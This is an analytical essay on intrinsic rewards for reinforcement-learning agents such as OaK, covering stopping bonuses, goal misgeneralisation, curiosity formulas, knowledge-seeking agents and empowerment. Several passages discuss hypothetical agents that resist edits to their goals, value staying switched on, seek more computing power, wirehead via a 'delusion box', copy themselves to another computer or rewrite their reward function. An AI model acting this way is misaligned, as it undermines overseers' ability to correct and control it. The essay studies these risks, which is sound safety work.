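Under the average-reward objective, even steady growth can lead to an option that never ends. Each extra step of waiting adds bg to the stopping value, but the agent forgoes the reward it would otherwise have earned. Neither amount depends on the size of the stock, so if one more step is worthwhile now, it always will be. Suppose the delivery robot usually earns 1 point per step, but while it collects money it earns no points and gains 2 coins per step. With a bonus weight of 0.6 per coin, the robot gains 1.2 points and gives up 1 for each step it spends collecting, so it would collect coins forever. With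 a bonus weight of 0.4, it would not start, because each step would add only 0.8 points.

The published experiments don't test this, because every feature in them is either 0 or 1. Many real resources have a limit too. Once a battery is full, waiting takes time and adds nothing, so the option stops. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) also suggests that limits help. It studies extra rewards that designers add to guide an agent's exploration. Some of these derive from a potential, a number that depends on the agent's situation and knowledge, and the agent receives the change in that number. The paper proves that if the potential only increases and has a bound, such rewards resist reward hacking, in which the agent settles on behaviour that collects the added reward at the expense of the real one. The theorem is not about stopping bonuses, but a designer could apply the same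 idea by giving each resource feature a ceiling.

The Alberta Plan may contain a ceiling of this kind by accident. Its first step proposes rescaling each feature by subtracting its running average and dividing by its recent spread. If a stock grew steadily, its running average would rise too, so the rescaled feature would eventually stop increasing. However, the plan proposes this rescaling to make learning more efficient, and it does not say whether the stopping bonus would use the rescaled feature.

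OaK's planner is also unlikely to choose an option that never ends, because such an option has no final state to value and the planner counts only the main reward along the way. In contrast, an option that ends after 99 steps keeps about 37 per cent of the value of its final state after discounting. Endless collecting is therefore mainly a danger while the agent practises, and a time limit on each option would prevent it. But the planner would still choose a short collecting option repeatedly if the main value function overvalued the resource.

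### How a means becomes an end

A value function should assign value to a resource only to the extent that it leads to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to pursue a resource beyond that point. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while keys earned nothing by themselves, so every key was worth collecting. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

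Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent remains competent but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

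They expect such substitutes for the reward, or proxies, to be common, because a complex world contains many things that correlate with reward and are easier to learn about or occur more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who care about food and love. The CoinRun agent's policy and value function learned different proxies, so such an agent's behaviour may not show what its value function rates highly. In OaK, that would matter as soon as the agent started planning with the value function.

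Steven Byrnes, who works on making such agents safe, describes the human version in a reply to Silver and Sutton, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward system would respond strongly if they took it, but they act on their learned value function, which rates taking it as bad. Some people also change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effects.

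Byrnes asks the reader to imagine writing a reward function and then finding that the agent avoids what it rewards, or rewrites the function. An agent that plans has to judge a plan before carrying it out, so it relies on a learned value function. Training makes the value function resemble the reward in familiar situations, but a creative planner will often consider unfamiliar ones.

OaK's planner uses the value function only to estimate the reward after an option ends, which limits the problem somewhat. But the agent's prediction of the reward during the option is also learned, and in a life with no fixed end, most of the reward comes after any single option ends.

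### Proxies that help a limited agent

A designer may also give an agent a proxy on purpose. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the standard by which a designer judges an agent's whole life from the reward the agent learns from. They called the standard fitness, by analogy with evolution. The optimal reward function is then the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when a particular agent learns from it, averaged over the environments the agent might find itself in:

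r* = the reward function r for which E[F(h)] is largest.

Here h is the history of a life in which the agent learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The designer could reward fitness directly, so the optimal reward function can't do worse than that. Singh and colleagues asked whether another reward function could do better.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step it was not hungry, and eating kept hunger away for one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after it drank, thirst had a one in ten chance of returning on each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that led to more fitness than the best direct reward for fitness penalized thirst.

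The best penalty was small, at 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the agent kept itself supplied with water and ate too little. Water was only a means to fitness here, and making it a final goal helped as long as the reward for it stayed small. The size of the extra reward determined whether the agent still served its main purpose, as the bonus weight did in Sutton's maze.

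The same group found a much larger effect with an agent that plans. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. Each time the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and it planned with a model that left out where it had already looked. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm on average, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function the researchers found, the planning bird ate about 409. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not recently done in the same place.

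How much such a proxy helps depends on the agent's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the bird see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead behaved optimally, and no extra reward improved it. A bird that could not plan ahead at all acted at random under any reward. Between these extremes, the extra reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers should often give limited agents goals that differ from the designers' own, and they conjecture that an agent without limits would not need this.

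A proxy reward that compensates for an agent's poor planning may no longer be needed once the agent learns to plan better, but it stays in place unless someone removes it. In the blind bird's best reward function, novelty counts almost seven times as much as eating. If the bird later learned to work out where the worm was, it would still have a reason to visit the empty corridors. OaK's stopping bonuses are safer in this respect, because the agent uses them to train options and leaves them out when it plans.

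### Separate reward signals in one agent

Byrnes uses another bird to argue that a single reward signal is sometimes the wrong design. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), he imagines a designer who wants a bird to learn to sing well. The obvious rule is to reward the bird more the better its song sounds. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and this rule rewards practice least when the bird sings badly and most needs to practise.

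Rewarding improvement doesn't solve this, because a bird that sings badly and improves slowly would get very little reward for practising, even though it should carry on. Byrnes proposes using two signals, a solution he says evolution also found. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides how the bird spends its time gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

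In OaK, the stopping bonus and the main reward have similarly separate roles. A self-set goal is easier to contain if it affects only how the agent carries out one activity. But the Alberta Plan leaves open how the agent decides what to practise, and Byrnes's bird needs its second signal for that decision.

When an agent learns from several signals, one part of it may work against another. Byrnes gives the example of a person who knows that a narrow footbridge is safe but is too frightened to cross it. He warns that the parts of an AI system might start to deceive or manipulate each other, but he does not think this is inevitable. A person using a chess program doesn't mind that it has a different aim, because it is not a powerful planner with aims in the wider world.

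By that measure, the options that Sutton and colleagues trained are fairly harmless. Each one is a learned habit for reaching a feature, and the planner works only on the main task. But they suggest a natural extension in which the agent also plans to improve the value functions of its subtasks. It would then look for ways to reach a feature, including ones it had never tried, and count the stopping bonus when rating them. The agent would learn better skills, but if the bonus were badly chosen, it would also plan how to collect it.

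### Does continual learning correct the drift?

A supporter of OaK can reply that the agents with the keys and the coin had stopped learning by the time of the test, whereas an OaK agent never stops. If it overrates something, it will get less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate, and it will eventually discard any subtask that doesn't help. Part of this reply is clearly right.

Suppose someone fits the vacuum cleaner with a mains cable. A full battery is then no longer useful, but the value function still overestimates its value by 10 points. If each wasted trip to the dock removes a tenth of the remaining error, the error falls below 1 point after 22 trips. Animals unlearn in a similar way. Singh and colleagues explain that a signal an animal values only because it predicts food loses its appeal unless food keeps following it. The opportunity to explore keeps its appeal without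 being paired with food, which is one reason psychologists think this reward is innate and evolved.

Continual learning should therefore correct the weights in OaK's main value function, but it will not change an intrinsic reward that a designer wrote into the agent. The bonus weight is harder to classify. The agent learned it, but because it is one of the highest values on record, it need not fall when the feature's ordinary weight falls. The subtask can keep its large bonus until the agent deletes the subtask.

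Experience also corrects overestimates better than underestimates. An agent that overrates a charging dock goes there and learns that it was wrong, but if it underrates something, it stays away and gets no evidence of the mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly expects handing back a key card to greatly reduce its reward may keep the card and never discover that handing it back would have been harmless. Exploration would help only if the agent sometimes tried actions it expected to be bad.

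Even a little variation in where a reward appears during training can help an agent learn to pursue the reward rather than its usual location. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent could then find it anywhere in the level. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary its position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the location.

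Contrary experience has to be common enough to correct a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest expected reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the situations that would expose it are rare enough. For example, a wrong goal that loses the agent 10 points once in 10,000 steps lowers its average reward by only 0.001 per step. The paper proposes training to minimise worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between what the agent earns in a situation and the most it could have earned there. A rare situation then counts as much as a common one. An OaK agent maximises its average reward in whatever situations the world presents, so it has the weakness described in the proof.

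Agents can also keep valuing features of an old goal after their task changes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them for another three million steps to find a second object. To test the agents, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

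Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model of these changes. In the model, training on a goal changes the agent's values only along the features of that goal and any features the agent confuses with them. This suggests that the old values survived because the first object was absent during the second stage of these runs, so the agent never had the chance to find it worthless. An agent that spent a long life in one world would meet old objects again and could correct its values. The evidence is narrow, since Brown and Young used one kind of neural network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages. A version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so early goals seem to have only a small advantage over later ones.

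They note that their findings fit with research on how neural networks lose the ability to learn. The reply on OaK's behalf therefore assumes a solution to continual learning, which Sutton names as the main obstacle to building the agent. An agent that learned new skills well but was slow to revise old values would be capable while still acting on outdated values.

Discarding useless subtasks adds less protection than it seems to. The agent judges an option's usefulness by the totals it computes when planning, which include the main value function's estimate for the state where the option ends. If the value function overrates a full battery, the charging option will look useful and the agent will keep it. The agent can recognise that the subtask has become pointless only after experience has corrected the value function.

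A vacuum cleaner that is corrected late makes some wasted trips to the dock. Byrnes is more concerned about plans that an agent needs to carry out only once, such as sending a copy of itself to another computer or editing its own reward function. The resulting reward would still update the value function, but by then the copy would be running elsewhere, or the reward function that was supposed to correct the agent would have changed.

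## Rewards for surprise, novelty and learning

Experience will not correct a curiosity reward, so whether a curious agent ever stops, and what it needs in the meantime, depends largely on the designer's formula. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity, from the early 1990s. Researchers have since tried many others. An example that shows how they differ is an agent that can watch either a fair coin being tossed repeatedly or a lamp that strictly alternates between on and off.

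### Five ways to reward curiosity

The simplest reward depends on how often the agent has visited a state before. A common version gives 1/√N for the Nth visit, which is 1 for the first visit, 0.1 for the hundredth and 0.01 for the ten-thousandth. Heads, tails, lamp on and lamp off all become familiar at about the same rate, so the reward for watching the coin or the lamp fades.

Counting works poorly when no two observations are exactly alike, as with a camera on a moving robot. Many researchers therefore reward prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and it earns more the further off its prediction turns out to be. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

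r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

Here x is the current observation, a is the action and x′ is the next observation. The function φ turns an observation into a list of features, and f is the agent's prediction of the features of x′. The formula squares the error in each feature and adds up the results. It is a special case of surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened next.

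If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. With the lamp, the error also starts at 0.25, but the agent soon predicts perfectly and gets no more reward, so it ends up watching the coin. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a television that changes channel at random would hold the agent's attention in the same way. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that learns badly, or sees only part of what is going on, will also get stuck on predictable things that it fails to predict.

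Choosing good features helps to some extent. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues proposed training the feature encoder φ by having a network predict an action from the observations before and after it. The features then mainly capture what the agent can affect, so they should exclude things like leaves blowing outside a window. This works less well when the agent can produce the noise itself, for example by pressing a button that changes the TV channel.

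Random network distillation, which Burda and other researchers also introduced in 2018, avoids predicting the future at all. It compares two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on whatever the agent observes. The reward is the squared difference between them,

r = ‖g(x′) − h(x′)‖²,

where h is the fixed network and g is the learner. The difference is large for an observation unlike any the agent has met, and it shrinks with repetition. The agent does not have to know which side the coin will land on, only to recognise heads and tails when it sees them, so the coin soon earns it as little as the lamp. A television with an endless supply of new pictures could still hold its attention.

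Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives hypothesis ν the probability w(ν) beforehand and w′(ν) afterwards, the gain in bits is

Σ w′(ν) log₂ [w′(ν) / w(ν)],

added up over all the hypotheses. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner knows that its charger is in one of eight rooms, each equally likely. An observation that rules out four of them yields 1 bit. After 3 bits the robot knows the answer and has nothing more to gain. A coin that the agent knows to be fair yields nothing. If the agent does not know how fair the coin is, the tosses keep yielding information, but ever more slowly, since each further bit takes about four times as many tosses in total.

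Lastly, learning progress is the drop in the agent's error over some recent period:

r = E(earlier) − E(now).

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed the idea for robots. The agent gets no reward for watching a coin being tossed, because its prediction error stays at 0.25. If its error in predicting a lamp starts at 0.25 and halves with each look, the rewards are 0.125, 0.0625, 0.03125 and so on, and their total never exceeds 0.25.

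That limit depends on how the designer treats forgetting. Suppose the agent forgets the lamp while it studies something else, so that its error rises back to 0.25, and then learns the lamp again. Conventional neural networks do forget in this way. If a rise in error counts as a negative reward, it cancels the reward for relearning. If the formula ignores rises, the agent can earn 0.25 from the same lamp each time it forgets and relearns it.

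Rewards for information gain add up in the same way. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes such a reward for language-model agents that look up documents to answer a question. A misleading document can leave the agent less certain than before, which makes the gain negative. The gains and losses add up to the agent's uncertainty at the start minus its uncertainty at the end, however many documents it reads. The total reward for curiosity about a single question is therefore limited, and an agent gains nothing by confusing itself first so that it can learn more later.

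### Playing games out of curiosity alone

Researchers usually add a curiosity reward to a main reward. Burda and colleagues tested curiosity by itself, training agents with prediction error as the only reward. They used 54 simulated environments, 48 of which were Atari video games. They recorded the game scores to measure performance but never gave them to the agents, which saw only the screen.

They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can indirectly teach an agent to play well. In some games, such as Breakout, an agent scores well when its only reward is one point for every step it is alive. Any reward that is always positive also encourages survival if it stops at death. With the signal removed, losing the last life only returned the agent to the start of the game.

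An agent using Pathak's features scored higher than one that pressed buttons at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and an agent using features from a random, untrained network did so in 70 per cent. In Breakout, the player scores points by bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks to knock them out. The curious agent kept hitting bricks because the pattern of those remaining became more complicated and harder to predict, and this also raised its score. In Super Mario Bros., when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game at once instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding.

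The agents also learned to avoid dying. Death carried no penalty, but it returned them to the opening of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Burda and colleagues write that death for such an agent is a transition "to be avoided only if it is boring". If death had led to a level the agent had never seen, the same reward would have favoured dying. Being switched off for good differs from dying in the game because no observation follows, so the agent can't get any more reward. Visit counts, prediction error and random network distillation never give a negative reward, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will rate staying on at least as highly as being off, and higher if it expects any surprise.

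It is unclear how far these results would carry over to a kitchen or a warehouse. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents scored points because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. A curious agent could do worse than one acting at random in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where exploring had little to do with scoring or the agent explored badly.

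They also tested curiosity as a supplement to a main reward. An agent started in a maze of nine rooms and earned one point for reaching the farthest room. With that reward alone, it never reached the goal, so it had nothing to learn from. With curiosity added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

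### What a curious agent needs

All the agents in these experiments had a fixed set of buttons. None could buy a better camera or rent a faster computer, so the experiments do not show whether curiosity leads to gathering resources. The reward formulas give some indication of what a more capable agent would gain from more resources.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner in a flat with 400 patches of floor earns 1/√N for each visit to a patch, where N is the number of times it has visited that patch. After 40,000 steps it has visited each patch about 100 times and earns 0.1 per step. If it can reach the staircase and the rest of the building, it earns 1 for its first visit to each new patch. Because the reward shrinks in any one place, a door key becomes worth having. Random network distillation has much the same effect, except that a new kind of sensor might also make the old flat look new again.

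An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching coin flips, because it can never learn to predict them. It has reason to stay switched on and keep the coin in motion, but it gains nothing by exploring further. Such an agent would be useless as an assistant, and it would probably need few resources. Fixing this flaw, known as the noisy-TV problem, makes the agent a better explorer and so gives it more use for resources.

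Learning progress shows this most clearly. The agent exhausts each subject and moves on, so it needs a steady supply of things that it can learn but has not learned yet. Better sensors and access to new places add to the supply. More computing power would instead increase the agent's need for new material. The lamp yields 0.25 in total whether the agent masters it in fifty looks or in five, so an agent that learns ten times as fast earns its reward sooner but also gets through ten times as many lamps in an hour.

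Rewarding information gain leads to similar behaviour as long as the agent's hypotheses are about the world at large. If they are only about where the charger is, the robot needs only a way to look into eight rooms. The designer's choice of hypotheses therefore matters as much as the reward formula.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have studied what an agent with unlimited computing power would do if knowledge were its only goal. This idealised agent gives a probability to every world that a computer program could simulate and updates these probabilities perfectly. No real computer could run it. It is related to AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent of this kind, which maximises reward.

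Laurent Orseau introduced one version of the knowledge-seeking agent that seeks entropy, meaning observations it finds hard to predict, and later, with colleagues, another that seeks information gain. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent, so it fails to work out which world it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, shows the difference in a small gridworld where one cell next to the starting position produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stop there and watch indefinitely. The information-seeking agent ignores the noise, because watching it would not change the agent's beliefs, and explores the rest of the grid.

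An agent of this second type also resists a form of cheating. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control everything it observes. They compare agents that seek reward, a set goal, correct predictions or knowledge. A reward-seeking agent can use the box to show itself the highest possible reward at every step. After that, the only remaining risk is that something might destroy or alter it. Ring and Orseau conclude that under reasonable circumstances it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as they expected. It has no reason to use the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations it fully controlled.

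An agent that seeks knowledge has to observe the world as it is, which counts in favour of curiosity as a goal. But curiosity doesn't make an agent safe, since a curious agent could break a dam to learn what happens.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) suggests that such an agent is not safe for itself either. Its theorem covers agents that can be relied on to learn any computable world, meaning that they eventually perform as well as is possible from wherever they have ended up. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to almost perfect reward forever. Under that assumption, any event either happens eventually or becomes something the agent can no longer bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The paper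 calls an agent in the second state incapacitated, because an advanced agent that cannot even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

The proof relies on such an agent having to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has jumped off a roof ten times without benefit. In some computable world that matches all of its experience so far, an eleventh jump brings perfect reward forever. An agent that never jumps again would do badly in that world, so an agent that can learn every world must jump again. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500.

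The theorem covers two agents that use expected information gain to decide when to explore. They explore less and less often because they start with a finite amount of uncertainty to resolve, but they never stop permanently. An agent that took into account the information it could gain later would have reason to leave the deadliest experiments until late. Thorough curiosity still conflicts with survival, and a curious agent will protect itself only as far as it recognises a danger and values what it would lose.

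AIXI avoids this outcome because it eventually stops exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always yields 0.5 per step. Another may yield 1 per step from some unknown moment onwards, or may never yield anything. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent considers it 99 per cent likely that the action will never work. Another attempt would be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the 0.5 and stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. They propose a different agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human, and calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more.

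### A world too big to finish learning

An ideal knowledge-seeking agent gradually runs out of things to learn because its initial uncertainty is finite and it never forgets. Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that real agents are in a very different position. Their big world hypothesis, as Amii summarised it for a 2023 seminar by Javed, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a small agent cannot store all the information in a much bigger world.

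Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the hypothesis is obvious, because the world contains many other agents, each with its own mind. An agent can only roughly approximate the world, and it has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in. He gives this as the ultimate reason why learning must continue. This argument is about performance on the main task, but it also affects curiosity. Suppose a robot can remember 100 rooms and lives in a building with 10,000. Learning a room takes an hour and earns one unit of learning progress. By the time the robot has visited every room, it has forgotten the first and can learn it again. It can therefore earn one unit an hour for as long as it runs, even if nothing in the building changes.

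The robot would earn far less if its reward also subtracted what it forgot about the other rooms. But to measure that forgetting, it would need to keep testing itself on rooms it had left, because a reward based only on what is in front of the robot leaves the forgetting out. In a building where people move the chairs, even a robot with perfect memory would never finish learning the rooms.

Curiosity is therefore open-ended in a big world, unlike in a video game. Designers who add a curiosity reward to a main reward often rely on it to fade once the agent knows its surroundings. Burda and colleagues gave curiosity a weight of 0.01 and the game score a weight of 1 in five games where points are rare, and curiosity helped in four of them. An agent that runs indefinitely needs a weight that stays right. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns one point a minute for cleaning, and exploring the neighbours'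 flats always brings three units of learning progress a minute. With a weight of 0.5 on progress, exploring earns 1.5 points a minute, and the robot never comes home to clean. With a weight of 0.2, exploring earns 0.6 points a minute, and the robot goes out only when its own floor is nearly clean.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turned the hypothesis into a goal that an agent can pursue. They call it interactivity. In the version they trained, the agent keeps a frozen copy of its present predictor alongside one that continues to learn, and compares their errors over the next T steps:

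interactivity = Σ [(error of the frozen copy)² − (error of the learning copy)²].

The sum is zero for coin flips, because learning does not help predict them, and zero for a pattern the agent already knows, because both copies predict it. It is high only where the agent would predict badly without learning but predicts well with it. Interactivity is thus a forward-looking form of learning progress.

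Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent with this goal falls short of its best possible performance if it ever stops learning, and that the most it can achieve rises with its capacity. In Bostrom's terms, the agent has a lasting instrumental reason to stay in operation and a use for more computing power, whatever its environment. This is about as close as anyone has come to a formal argument that a curiosity reward would make an agent want resources, although the agents in the experiments could not increase their own capacity, which the researchers set. Deeper networks achieved much higher interactivity, and wider ones slightly higher.

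In those experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. It had to behave in ways that a frozen predictor would get wrong and a learning one would get right. Networks whose layers only multiply and add learned to produce shifting waves that kept the learning going. Standard networks, which also have a nonlinear step between layers, soon failed to produce anything predictable, and their interactivity collapsed. So currently, the networks most people would use cannot sustain this kind of curiosity for long, which is another case of the difficulty that is delaying OaK.

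The set-up closely resembles a delusion box, because the agent controls everything it observes. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing there, but an agent that seeks interactivity can gain a great deal, because it is rewarded for learning to predict its own experience, whether or not that experience contains information about the world. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest also using interactivity as an intrinsic reward in ordinary environments, where they expect it to direct exploration. A capable agent might instead find it easier to generate its own patterns to learn. It would then need computing power and protection from interruption, but not instruments for observing the world.

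Belikov's review treats such ruts as a general weakness of intrinsic rewards, which often fail to produce lasting exploration or increasingly complex behaviour. One experiment Belikov proposes would place agents in an environment with limited resources, where they could not keep up habits that would otherwise be stable. For example, an agent that has to find energy cannot watch a coin forever. The remedy may well work, but it works by making the agent depend on resources, which the agent would probably learn to value.

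### Does curiosity have to be built in?

In the July 2026 interview, Sutton suggested turning measured learning progress into an internal reward. He summed up the idea as learning bringing positive feedback and compared it to an old Chinese saying about the joy of learning and practising. Jin reports Sutton's reasoning that an agent that leaves a problem once it can learn nothing more from it will always be learning about as efficiently as it can. Sutton did not explain how the agent should weigh this reward against its main one. If learning progress only determines what the agent practises, its influence is limited in much the same way as a stopping bonus's influence. If the agent adds it to the main reward, the planner will also look for ways to obtain it.

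Steven Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is plausibly essential. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he assumes that future general AI will need such a drive, an innate part of the reward like hunger in people, or it "just won't work". An AI that already knows a lot and is trying to invent a better solar cell can seek out surprises because it has learned from experience that they lead to better solar cells. An AI that knows nothing has had no such experience, so it needs the drive to get started. Byrnes therefore expects that developers will need the drive early in training and can probably turn it off later.

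Byrnes doubts that curiosity alone would be enough. An undirected curious agent might ignore the physical universe and spend eternity simulating Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that produces endlessly intricate patterns. Or it might study the shapes of clouds and take no notice of people. The agent that learned to predict its own waves is a small working example of this problem. He notes that human newborns seem to have a mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech, and he expects that AI will need something similar.

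Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an AI can behave in usefully curious ways without an inner drive to do so. He separates curiosity as something people enjoy for its own sake, as a drive that evolution gave them, and as a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. A capable AI will need the behaviours, which include noticing when something surprises it and investigating until it understands. But it could do this because it has worked out that knowledge will help, just as it could avoid trucks without fearing death.

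*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an agent might decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much better its decisions are likely to be once it has that information. Even if the agent can't calculate the value of looking at an odd patch of ground that happens to hide treasure, it can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It could then always investigate strange squawks from the bathroom, but investigate discoloured ground only when doing so takes little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most likely method for a superintelligence, though not a certain one.

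Burda's maze supports Byrnes on the early stage of learning. The agent without curiosity never reached the ninth room, so it had no success from which to learn that exploring leads to reward. A commenter on Soares's post makes the same objection, asking how an AI would become clever enough to plan its exploration. Another commenter replies that an AI, unlike an animal, can pool the experience of thousands of copies, so that even crude random exploration finds what is there, and can learn from the huge record of things people have already tried. That is a good reply for language models, but it is weaker for the agents Sutton wants to build, which are supposed to learn mainly from their own experience. For those agents, a built-in curiosity reward looks hard to avoid.

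If so, much depends on whether developers can remove it afterwards. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that an AI might replace a curiosity drive with a more efficient calculation. But it also describes an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses to be changed into one that seeks happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. An agent that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same kind of reason to refuse an edit that made it value something else. It is therefore safest to switch the reward off early, before the agent can foresee the change and work against it. The value function would still rate exploration too highly for a while, but further experience can correct this error.

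Doing without a curiosity drive would not limit an agent's demand for resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and cares only about eating the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and the whole of one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, without ever repeating one. Once further improvement became negligible, it would make the best cheesecake over and over until the end of time. It would stop exploring but keep using resources, because its goal is to eat that cheesecake.

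Soares disagrees with people who hope that a curious AI would keep humans around because there is so much to learn about them. He thinks keeping humans is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. The reward formulas mostly support his view. An agent rewarded for prediction error could satisfy its drive by tossing a coin, and one rewarded for information gain stops getting reward from whatever it has understood. An agent rewarded for learning progress would have more reason to keep people, because they keep changing and are partly predictable, but it would not need them if it could generate its own puzzles. Even if an agent did keep people to study, curiosity alone would give it no reason to treat them well.

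## Rewards for having control over the environment

A curious agent values a key or a new tool only if it leads to something to learn. Some researchers instead reward an agent directly for being able to affect its surroundings. Their usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one quantity to cover the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account, all of which bring more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves available to them in a position.

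### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is a form of mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. Suppose someone tosses a coin to set a switch in the hall, and the switch controls a lamp in the kitchen. A person in the kitchen can tell from the lamp which way the switch is set. That is 1 bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If faulty wiring makes the lamp do the opposite one time in ten, the lamp gives about 0.53 bits, and if the wire is broken, it gives none.

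For an agent, a sequence of actions takes the place of the switch, and what the agent senses afterwards takes the place of the lamp. Its empowerment in state s is

empowerment(s) = the largest value, over all ways of choosing A, of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

Starting from state s, A is the sequence of actions the agent takes, S′ is the state it then senses, and H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows what the agent did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know. An agent therefore has high empowerment if it can reliably produce each of many different outcomes.

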